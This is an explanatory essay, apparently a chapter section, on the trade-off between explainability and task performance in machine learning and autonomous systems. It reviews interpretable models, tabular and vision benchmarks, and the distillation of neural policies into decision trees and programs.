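# Explainability and task performance in autonomous systems: the trade-off between them, and whether explainability can be scored with one number

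## What does it mean to trade explainability against performance?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, with little or no human input. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones, and software agents that read files and run commands on a computer. Explainability is how well a stated audience can understand, by any means, why such a system produced an output or action. Task performance is how well the system does its job, measured in terms specific to that job, such as collisions avoided for a car, accuracy for a program that reads X-rays, or the share of tests passed for an agent that writes code. Designers and regulators often assume that a system must give up some task performance to become easier to explain.

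An autonomous system chooses its actions using a policy, a rule for picking an action based on what the system observes. An engineer can write a policy by hand ("if an object is closer than one metre, stop"), but more often now a computer fits it to data or to the results of trial and error. This is machine learning, and it produces a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Some models are policies, while others are classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories such as "obstacle" and "clear path". Much of the early argument about explainability concerned classifiers, and conclusions about them do not necessarily apply to policies, because a policy's mistakes change what it observes next.

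### What needs explaining, and to whom

Suppose a delivery robot stops in the middle of a pavement for no visible reason. Its camera feeds a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units whose numbers mean little to a person reading them. The network has misclassified a long shadow as a kerb, and the robot's policy is to stop at kerbs.

An explanation could describe how the network tells kerbs from other things in general and where it tends to go wrong. It could also describe why a particular image made the robot stop, or what the robot appears to be doing and will do next. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call an explanation of all a model's outcomes global and an explanation of one outcome local. An explanation of the robot's visible behaviour fits neither label well, since a robot can make its next move obvious with a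 flashing light without revealing anything about its network.

The audience matters as much, so calling the robot explainable is not very informative unless we name the audience. A bystander with a pushchair wants to know, within a second or two, whether the robot is about to move. A spoken "waiting" is enough, and a diagram of the network would be useless. The engineer who looks after the fleet already knows that the robot stopped. She needs to identify the shadow as the cause and find out how many other shadows will have the same effect. If a cyclist swerved round the robot and fell, an accident investigator would need a record of what the sensors registered and when, which version of the software was running, and whether the robot would have stopped without the shadow. She would also need some assurance that the account is true, because the manufacturer may prefer a different one. Rosenfeld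 and Richardson similarly divide audiences into regular users, expert users and outside entities, and they point out that two users may understand the same material to different degrees.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to make a learned system explainable is to build it from an interpretable model, one whose structure a person can follow. The standard example is a short decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she describes interpretable models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what experts know about the field. She doubts that one definition of interpretability could serve every field.

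The alternative is to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For the robot, this might be a heat map over the camera image, with the shadow shown in red.

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of these predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would be a false explanation of how the first model works. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "justification" for reasons to accept a decision that need not be related to how the system reached it. "I stopped for your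 safety" might be an example.

Simulatability is how well a person given the model or explanation can predict the system's output. It differs from faithfulness, and an explanation can have one without the other. In Rudin's example, someone who had learned the false rule about race could still predict the system's outputs fairly well. A printout of every number in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but no one could predict anything from it. Testing either property takes effort, so researchers often use a proxy measure that is easy to compute, such as the number of rules in a model.

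### Dominance, the frontier and the operating point

The usual way to distinguish a real trade-off from bad design is the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. The frontier is the set of options that no other available option dominates, so among them a gain on one goal always means a loss on another.

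The table lists four invented controllers for the delivery robot. The explainability column shows the results of a simulatability test, in which trained operators watch the robot and predict its next move.

| Controller | Deliveries on time | Moves predicted by operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of ten rules | 82% | 90% | On the frontier |
| Small decision tree | 90% | 75% | On the frontier; operating point |
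| Small neural network with spoken messages | 88% | 60% | Dominated by the tree |
| Large neural network | 95% | 40% | On the frontier |

The small network is worse than the tree on both punctuality and predictability, so a company that runs it can improve both by switching to the tree. A company that already runs the tree faces a trade-off. Switching to the large network would give it 5 more on-time deliveries in every hundred, but operators would make 35 fewer correct predictions in every hundred. The operating point is the option on the frontier that the company deploys, in this case the tree. The definition of the frontier doesn't determine which option that should be, so the company has to judge how much each goal is worth.

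The frontier also covers only the controllers somebody has built. A fifth one could dominate several of these tomorrow.

### From Breiman's grades to DARPA's chart

The belief that explainability and performance conflict is older than most of today's autonomous systems. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) criticized his fellow statisticians for their attachment to simple equations and urged them to judge models by how well they predict. He wrote that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction, and put "interpretability" in brackets after "simplicity" as though the two were the same.

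Breiman's evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests on ten data sets. A random forest builds many trees, say 50 or 100, with some randomness in how each is built, and combines their predictions by vote. The forest made fewer errors on all ten data sets. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a set of diabetes records. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

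Breiman based his marks for prediction on measured error, but his marks for interpretability were his own opinion. That opinion drew on some experience. He once showed a tree about delays in criminal trials to some Colorado judges, one of whom remarked afterwards that he had always known the people in a certain district were dragging their feet. The comparison also covers only one way of growing trees, and Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow.

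People who cite Breiman for the trade-off tend to leave out that he went on to reject the choice, arguing that the goal is accurate information and that a complex model may supply more of it. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, which doctors can read) had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. The two variables that looked most important in the regression gave an error rate of 22.9% when he ran it on them alone, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient survives. The forest picked out two other variables, and either of them alone gave 14.3% in a forest. So the readable equation had misled its readers about the disease. This is a good argument about medicine, where Breiman wanted to learn about the world that produced the data, but the accident investigator wants to know why one machine did one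 thing.

Fifteen years later, in August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme on explainable AI. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), refers to an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning (neural networks of many layers) at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. A day later the programme's manager, Gunning, showed applicants a chart of the same idea. The chart, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), plots the names of learning techniques with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Neither axis has numbers, and one label reads "Explainability (notional)".

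The chart was a sketch, drawn without plotting any data. Rudin made this complaint in 2018 and added that such charts encourage people to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame the difference on interpretability. DARPA acknowledged that the chart was a sketch. Gunning's programme update of November 2017 still labelled it "notional", and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) does the same, saying only that there "seems to be" a tension. *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reproduces the chart under the question of why anyone might not insist on interpretability, to illustrate the view that black-box methods are more accurate.

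DARPA used the chart to recruit researchers, whom it paid to try to move the frontier by developing techniques that were more explainable at a high level of performance. The 2017 version marks "Today" and "Tomorrow" to show the shift DARPA hoped for.

The chart also fits its own programme poorly. Half of the programme's test problems were about policies for simulated autonomous systems such as drones, for which prediction accuracy is the wrong measure. By 2017 the performance axis was labelled "Learning Performance", which is broader but was supported by no additional data. The chart has a single axis for explainability, although the same 2016 slides list five kinds of measure for the effect of an explanation, from users' satisfaction to whether they can correct the system's errors.

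### What the trade-off claims

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) formulate the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. They find the rationale easy to understand. The models that perform best on hard tasks tend to be large, to store what they have learned in forms that don't match human concepts, and to combine their inputs in ways that nobody can analyze one input at a time.

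The word "some" limits the claim to certain tasks, so a task on which a simple model does as well as a complex one is not a counterexample. "Necessarily" is too strong if taken literally, because a team with a dominated system can improve explainability and performance at the same time. The claim only makes sense for models that are already on the frontier.

Crook and colleagues direct most of their criticism at Rudin, who holds that the trade-off is largely a myth. Part of her case concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large, she expects it to include a simple model. They object that she has not shown that the set is large in every field, or that a large set must contain a simple model. A decision tree that has to draw thousands of fine distinctions is also no longer easy to follow. Even if a good simple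 model exists, it may take too long to find, because finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast.

For images and language, they add that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for simple models and fell well short of what networks later achieved by learning their own. They also think she dismisses post-hoc explanations too quickly. They cite a test of heat-map methods that Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed, so it is at least possible to tell better methods from worse ones.

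They propose including development time in the trade-off. They argue that when this time is fixed, some tasks force a choice between performance and explainability, but with more time, a team may find a model that improves on its previous best in both. Another month's work on the delivery robot might produce a tree with which it makes 93% of its deliveries on time and is no harder to predict. They insist that if a team spends a year crafting an interpretable model, it should be compared with a black box that has had a year's work on explaining it. This seems right, and many comparisons would not meet this condition.

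They then recast the whole matter as a problem of minimising cost over time. At each step the system in use has a cost:

cost = *k* / (*a* × performance + *b* × explainability)

Here *k* is a constant, and the weights *a* and *b* depend on the risks of the setting. A court might put more weight on explainability and a hospital more on performance. Developers choose a sequence of actions (build, refine, explain, deploy) to keep regret low, where regret is the difference between the total cost of their sequence and that of the best possible one. This helps organise the decision, but calculating regret requires a number for explainability, which Crook and colleagues do not supply. Their illustration has an explainability axis from 0% to 100%, but it too is an idealised drawing.

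People who say that explainability trades off against performance may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. They may mean that a trade-off must exist, at least for some tasks and a fixed amount of effort. They may mean that the trade-off is large in practice, which has to be measured and could differ between a loan classifier, a drone and a coding agent. Or they may mean that it can be read off a single explainability axis, as on DARPA's chart, which requires a scalar measure, one number for a system's explainability as a whole. The invented robots already raise a problem for this last claim. If passers-by instead of trained operators were asked to predict the next move, the small network that talks might well score highest, and then no robot in the table would dominate it any more.

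## Does a more explainable model have to be less accurate?

The trade-off is easiest to study in models that only predict, because their accuracy has an agreed measure and a wrong prediction doesn't change the next input. Explainability has no agreed measure or even definition. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) avoid having to define it by assuming only that someone can judge each available model interpretable or not, for the task and audience at hand, without consulting the training data. The interpretable models might be decision trees below a certain depth, or neural networks whose heat maps a panel of annotators finds sensible. They then ask how accuracy changes when the learning algorithm can choose only from the interpretable models.

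### What a constraint does to error

Call the full set of models *H* and the interpretable ones within it *I*. A model's risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. The learner can't observe risk, so it picks the model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. The risk of that model has two parts:

risk = best(*H*) + (risk − best(*H*))

Here best(*H*) is the approximation error, the lowest risk of any model in *H*, which would remain even if the learner chose perfectly. The part in brackets is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a model based on a limited sample.

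Every model in *I* is also in *H*, so best(*I*) can't be lower than best(*H*). A constraint therefore never improves the best available accuracy. This part of the belief in a trade-off is sound, but it would also hold for a constraint unrelated to interpretability.

Removing models from the set can, however, reduce estimation error. Let *g* be the largest gap, across all the models in the set, between a model's error rate on the training examples and its risk. The chosen model's risk is at most *g* above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the set's best model, which is at most *g* above that best model's risk. So the estimation error, which is the difference between the chosen model's risk and the best model's, is at most 2*g*. Removing models can't increase *g* and often reduces it. When *g* falls, so does the upper limit on estimation error. The error itself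 usually falls too, but this isn't guaranteed.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. In this invented example, the best possible large network has an error rate of 8%, and the best possible short decision tree has one of 10%. Training on 500 patient records adds an estimation error of 7 percentage points for the network and 2 for the tree. For both models, this added error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

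| Patient records | Large network | Short tree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 + 7 = 15% | 10 + 2 = 12% |
| 3,125 | 8 + 2.8 = 10.8% | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8% |
| 50,000 | 8 + 0.7 = 8.7% | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2% |

A hospital that insists on the tree gains 3 points of accuracy if it has 500 records but loses 1.5 points if it has 50,000. The ranking here depends on the number of records, whereas DARPA's chart placed techniques as if each had a fixed accuracy.

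Dziugaite and colleagues use this analysis to reconcile findings that interpretability reduced accuracy with findings that it improved accuracy. Both can be correct, but the theory can't be used to predict which result a given team will get, because nobody knows best(*H*) or best(*I*) for a real problem, and large networks often have much less estimation error than a worst-case bound like 2*g*. The table also leaves out computation, which matters because a short logical formula, like an optimal tree, can be intractable to find even where a longer one is easy to find.

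### Why a simple model may be nearly as good

The hospital's loss at 50,000 records comes from the two-point gap between best(*I*) and best(*H*). Rudin argues that this gap is close to zero for most data held in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each measurement. Her theoretical argument, developed with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr and restated in her essay on Breiman, rests on the Rashomon set.

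If the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one, is large, it will contain a complicated model that predicts well along with every model within some small distance of it. A wiggly curve, for example, has smoother curves near it, and if the distance is large enough, some of them will belong to a simpler class, such as polynomials of lower degree. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ of it, then every ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a good simple model. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as there are balls that fit without overlapping.

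Rudin expects the set of about equally good models to be large when the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, two patients with identical records may fare differently. Such noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so the analyst moves to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are about equally good.

The argument therefore requires that outcomes be noisy enough and that simple models can closely approximate complicated ones. Rudin accepts that the noise condition holds less well for images and language, since whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, does not depend on chance. She also grants that very complicated networks dominate such problems.

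Even where the noise condition holds, choosing a simple model from the Rashomon set can reduce accuracy by up to the set's margin. The condition about imitation also comes close to assuming the conclusion. And a polynomial of lower degree is mathematically simpler, but that doesn't mean a nurse could follow it. The argument explains well why people have often found no trade-off where they looked for one, but a team with a new data set still has to check. Checking has become easier because software can now list every good sparse decision tree for some data sets.

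Rudin formed her view through practical work. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. No complicated method improved on logistic regression. The engineers could also understand the regression model, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which raised overall accuracy. This gain doesn't appear in the table above or in any benchmark that tests every method on the same finished data set.

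She also recalls a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac. Hoadley reported that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception.

### Benchmarks on tabular data

Later comparisons suggest that Hoadley's result was fairly ordinary. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge compared the two kinds of model on nearly 100 classification data sets and report that a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them, though it presumably lost some on the rest. Hammann and Wouters, in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied models that estimate what a new product will cost to make, and report evidence that accuracy falls as explainability rises. They also propose that people want to interact more with a model when their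 task is uncertain, which makes explainability matter more to them. If so, Rudin's result may be a fortunate one, since explainability would sacrifice the least accuracy on noisy problems, where people also want it most.

The strongest interpretable competitors on tabular data are generalized additive models, which fit one curve to each input and add up the curves' values. The predicted risk of reoffending, for example, can fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't represent. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that also includes tables for selected pairs of inputs. Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models in particular. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes their result as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but notes that it rests on a narrow choice of data sets.

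Billa and colleagues' own benchmark is much broader. It covers 216 real data sets and 16 interpretable methods: 137 data sets and nine methods for regression (predicting a number), and 79 data sets and seven methods for classification (predicting a yes or no). To keep the decision trees readable, the team capped their depth at six. The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy any of them loses relative to a black box. It does show how much the result of such a comparison can depend on which interpretable method a sceptic picks.

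In regression, the choice of interpretable model matters a great deal. Explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, and then linear models. In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a very crude method, did badly, but the rest overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking. This is roughly what we would expect from the Rashomon argument when yes-or-no outcomes are noisy. For regression, judging all interpretable models by a linear one greatly overstates the loss in accuracy.

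Symbolic regression also behaved much like the tree in the hospital example. It did exceptionally well on small data sets but less well relative to other methods on larger ones, and more search time didn't help. The equations stayed very short however much data there was, and Billa and colleagues think the method's penalty on equation length prevented it from capturing finer patterns.

The benchmark also measured an "interpretability tax" in computing time. A method that searches for the best small tree took about a hundred times as long as the standard tree-growing method. Its trees were much smaller and predicted about as well or slightly worse. More expressive methods, such as explainable boosting machines, needed ten to a hundred times the computation of the simplest ones. But the final fit of any model was limited to 300 seconds on a single processor core, so the extra time hardly matters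 to a hospital that refits its model once a year, though it does matter to a firm that refits every few minutes.

A direct comparison with black boxes comes from Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, which introduces a model with a cap on the number of parts that a reviewer would have to inspect. Most of the parts are patterns of one or two conditions, each with a weight. The model has a pattern variant and an arithmetic variant, which adds terms such as the product of two inputs. Its rivals include XGBoost and LightGBM, which build large collections of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Another rival is RuleFit, which extracts rules from such a collection. The measure of performance is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guesswork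 and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over 24 real data sets:

| Model | Mean AUC | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| Budgeted model, pattern variant | 0.900 | 140 |
| Budgeted model, arithmetic variant | 0.898 | 134 |

An additive model with pairwise terms comes within about a tenth of an AUC point (a point is 0.01) of the best black box. Using only about 140 components lowers AUC by roughly one point. The panel also has 16 synthetic data sets, most of them designed so that inputs matter mainly in combination. Across all 40 data sets, the arithmetic variant uses 14 to 28 times fewer components than the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machine, and its AUC is 1.2 to 1.4 points lower.

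Krishnamoorthy finds no statistically significant difference between this variant and either kind of boosted tree. I wouldn't rely on that result, because the variant lost to LightGBM on 26 data sets and won on 13. The component count is also a rough proxy, because it treats a leaf of a tree, a weighted pattern and a single cell of a lookup table as equal units. A person would read an explainable boosting machine as a set of curves, not cell by cell.

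The averages don't show that the better of the two budgeted variants beat every rival by 0.5 to 1 point on three small medical data sets, of 155, 303 and 768 patients. The smallest concerns hepatitis and is apparently the one on which Breiman's forest had beaten logistic regression. Picking the better variant afterwards somewhat overstates the advantage, but the result fits the theory about limited data. Performance drops more if the model is shrunk in the wrong way. With patterns alone, and nothing to detect inputs that matter only in combination, the model had 42 components and a mean AUC of 0.82 across all 40 data sets, about 9 points below the full pattern variant. The synthetic data sets probably exaggerate this drop, since Krishnamoorthy built them to contain such combinations.

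The budgeted model doesn't always need the extra computing time that Billa and colleagues describe. Tuning the pattern variant took 7.3 seconds on average, about the same as the boosted trees, compared with 126 seconds for RuleFit.

### Whether people find the interpretable model easier

We have assumed so far that an additive model or a short tree is easier to understand than a forest. *It’s Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this on people, using two public data sets. The first has 1,044 records of Portuguese pupils, and the models predict who will fail. The second has 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the models predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000. The team recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first and 168 who worked in property for the second.

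Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, shown either on its own or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown with its diagram, or a linear regression, shown with its formula. All participants saw a general description of the system and a ranking of the inputs by overall importance. They then predicted the model's output for one pupil or house, a test of simulatability, and named the model's most important input.

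Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, though individual models did differ. People predicted outputs best with a black box in both settings, without SHAP for the pupils and with SHAP for the houses. They were worst at naming the most important input with the decision tree, because many chose the question at the top of the diagram, whether or not it mattered most. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, since the plain black box gave people the least to read.

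This result counts against treating interpretability as a property of a type of model. But the study tested a limited kind of understanding. Each person predicted one output per model, and someone who works in property can probably guess that a model will rate a large house by the water as expensive without knowing how the model works. The team also admits that the question about the most important input confused some participants, who answered it only for the case they were shown. An engineer trying to find out why the model failed on certain houses would need the formula that these participants found confusing.

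How much the models differed in performance depended on the measure. The best black box and the best interpretable model were less than one percentage point apart in accuracy in both settings. But the county's assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they care most about the share of houses at the top of the list that belong there. By that measure, XGBoost scored 85% and the best interpretable model, the decision tree, scored 78%. For the pupils, with the same limit of a quarter, the best black box and the best interpretable model tied at 77%.

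The two halves of the study are hard to combine because no participant saw XGBoost. The forest they did see scored 78% on the houses, the same as the tree, so the model people could predict well didn't have XGBoost's 7-point advantage. However, people who see only a list of important inputs might well have predicted XGBoost just as accurately.

### Images, concepts and the side channel

A short decision tree over pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. The usual way to make an image classifier more interpretable is to add a layer of concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts whether the picture shows concepts such as whiskers or a tail, and a second step, often a simple weighted sum, uses those predictions to classify the picture as "cat". A reader can then trace the answer back to the concepts.

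Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin and five colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), claim that interpretable methods lose no accuracy even on the most challenging vision benchmarks, citing a 2020 paper on concept bottlenecks as one example. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, cite the same paper for the method but write that early models of this type were significantly less accurate than black boxes. Both claims may be right for different data, because a bottleneck loses accuracy only to the extent that its concepts leave out information the task needs. Debot and Marra think a complete list of concepts is often infeasible.

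The common remedy is a side channel, an extra path that carries information from the image to the final step without passing through the concepts. It restores the accuracy, but the model may then rely on numbers that nobody can interpret and, in the extreme case, may not use the concepts at all. Debot and Marra measure this reliance by running the model twice, once normally and once with the side channel set to a value that doesn't depend on the image. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of images for which the two predictions agree. They also add a penalty for disagreement to the training objective, and a designer can vary its weight to find which combinations of accuracy and independence are achievable.

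One test used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels such as "grey hair". For a model whose final step is a weighted sum, the most accurate version scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, a loss of 0.19 points. With the penalty, the largest weights in predicting "young" moved from unnamed numbers in the side channel to concepts like grey hair. However, the penalty is the restriction that lowers accuracy least. Closing the channel completely would lower it more, because the labels don't contain everything the task requires.

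The other test asked for the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are which digit is in each image, and they are enough to work out the sum. Models with a neural network as the final step could reach high accuracy without the side channel, but they still relied on it when Debot and Marra trained them for accuracy alone. That was a dominated design, because the penalty corrected the reliance with no real loss of accuracy. Models with a simpler final step were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel or independent of it and very inaccurate. A weighted sum can't represent even a rule like "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so training puts the missing combinations into the side channel. When Debot and Marra gave one rule-based model better rules, taken from decision trees, it came close to perfect accuracy and close to full independence from the side channel.

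Even a perfect score leaves the concepts unexplained, because an ordinary neural network still predicts them from the pixels. The delivery robot that mistook a shadow for a kerb would correctly report that it stopped because it had detected a kerb. The engineer still wouldn't know why it mistook the shadow for a kerb, because that happened inside the neural network, which nobody can read.

### Where the cost is close to zero

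For tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as credit, reoffending and much of medicine, a team can expect to lose almost no accuracy by using a good additive model. A model with about a hundred rules loses about one AUC point on average, though it may be more accurate than a less explainable model if the team has only a few hundred records. The loss can be substantial when the model is linear or has very few rules, when inputs matter mainly in combination, or when only the top of the ranking counts, as it did for the assessors. A team can measure the loss on its own data by fitting both kinds of model, which usually takes an afternoon.

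For images, the trade-off depends on whether people can name the features that matter. If they can, a concept model may lose a fraction of a point of accuracy. Otherwise, it must lose either accuracy or part of its explanation. The claim that vision models, too, can be interpretable without losing accuracy seems too strong to me, and Rudin's more recent argument, which relies on noise, supports it less than her earlier writing did.

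## What does explainability cost in robots, vehicles and other systems that act?

A robot can be hard to understand in two ways, and fixing either may make it perform worse. Its policy may be a neural network that nobody can read, including the engineers who need to understand it, and a short decision tree may not do the job as well. The robot's behaviour may also puzzle people nearby, even if its policy is only ten lines long, and making its next move obvious to them may require a longer route.

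### Copying a network into a tree

Researchers usually train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which a training program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the policy to collect more reward, a score that the designer attaches to good outcomes. This works well for networks, whose weights the program can nudge a little at a time, and badly for trees. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree trained directly reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts. The usual method is therefore to train a network first and then copy it into something readable, which is called distillation. It goes as follows:

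1. Run the trained network (the expert) and record each state it meets, together with the action it picks there.
2. Fit a tree (the student) that predicts the action from the state, as an ordinary classifier would.
3. Run the student in the simulator and record the states that it gets into.
4. Compute what the expert would have done in each of those states, and label the state with that action.
5. Add the new examples to all the old ones, fit a new student, and go back to step 3.

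After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the best student. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced this loop as DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Stopping after step 2 is called behaviour cloning.

Steps 3 to 5 deal with a problem that classifiers don't have, which is that one mistake can lead to others. Suppose the delivery robot chooses an action ten times a second on a 100-second trip, for a total of *T* = 1,000 actions, and the student disagrees with the expert in a share ε = 0.0001 of the states that the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the robot would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per trip. But one bad turn may leave it with a wheel off the pavement, where the expert never goes and the student has no examples to copy. It may then choose wrongly at every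 remaining step. There are *T* chances of a first mistake, each with probability ε, and each can spoil up to *T* steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as *T*²ε, or 100 per trip, and some problems reach that limit.

With the loop, the student also learns from the states that students get into. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most about *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is the error on the students' own states and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always steer the robot back onto the pavement within a few steps, *u* would be small and the extra cost would grow only in proportion to the length of the trip. If one wrong action puts the robot under a lorry, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental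 Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no algorithm can fix this in general, because in some problems errors compound with the square of the length even if the learner can consult the expert at any time.

A short decision tree that can't represent what the expert does will have an error ε that more data can't remove. This error is the whole loss for a classifier, but for a policy it may be multiplied by the number of steps. Trees that classify almost as well as networks therefore may not drive almost as well.

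### The first distilled policies

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, noticed that the loop treats all disagreements with the expert alike, although most of them don't matter. In their example, the expert walks left almost to the end of a corridor and then steps down to collect the full reward. A student that always walks left differs from the expert only in the state where it should step down, but it earns nothing. Measured by agreement with the expert, it still ranks above a student that always walks right, which disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a reward at the other end nearly as large as the expert's.

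Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much is at stake there:

weight of a state = value of the best action − value of the worst action

The values are the expert's estimates of the total reward still to come. A state in which every action leads to much the same result gets almost no weight, so the tree doesn't add branches for it. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score of 21, while the unweighted loop needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and the unweighted loop needed 3,459, so VIPER's last point took 642 more nodes. Cart-pole needed three nodes. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% less than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

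A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read, and one with 769 probably is too. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. They checked a 31-node tree that had played a simplified Pong perfectly in every test, and the checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball. They added one node, and the checker then proved in seconds that the tree never loses. The original network didn't fail from that position, but they couldn't tell whether it would fail from another. Checking how far a Pong state could change before the chosen action changed took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states, and on a fifth the checker hadn't finished after an hour. Verification tools for networks have improved since, but *A Survey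 on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to deployment.

The Pong tree also had an advantage that a robot on a pavement wouldn't have, because other software had already extracted its inputs from the screen as a handful of numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball.

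Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network that drives a simulated racing car into a short program instead of a tree. A human first supplied a sketch of the program, in which "if" conditions switch between simple feedback controllers of the kind found in thermostats and cruise control. The algorithm then searched for conditions and constants that made the program imitate the network. The resulting rule for the accelerator fits on three lines and uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. When the team left out the step that collects states from the program's own driving, they searched for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish a lap.

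The program was 13% slower than the network on one training track and 45% slower on the other. On four unfamiliar tracks, the program finished every time, while the network always crashed. For several years people took this as evidence that readable policies work better in new situations, which would be a large benefit to weigh against the slower laps.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler cause, that the program got round sharp bends because it drove slowly. They halved the network's reward for speed and retrained it. The times below are per lap.

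| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% of networks finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The cautious networks trained on Aalborg beat the program on all three of their tracks, so the program's advantage there came from its speed rather than from being a program. On G-Track-1 the program is still ahead. The percentages include only the networks that had learned to finish their training track, which was 13 out of 30 for G-Track-1 and 4 out of 15 for Aalborg, so the cautious reward can produce a good network but usually doesn't.

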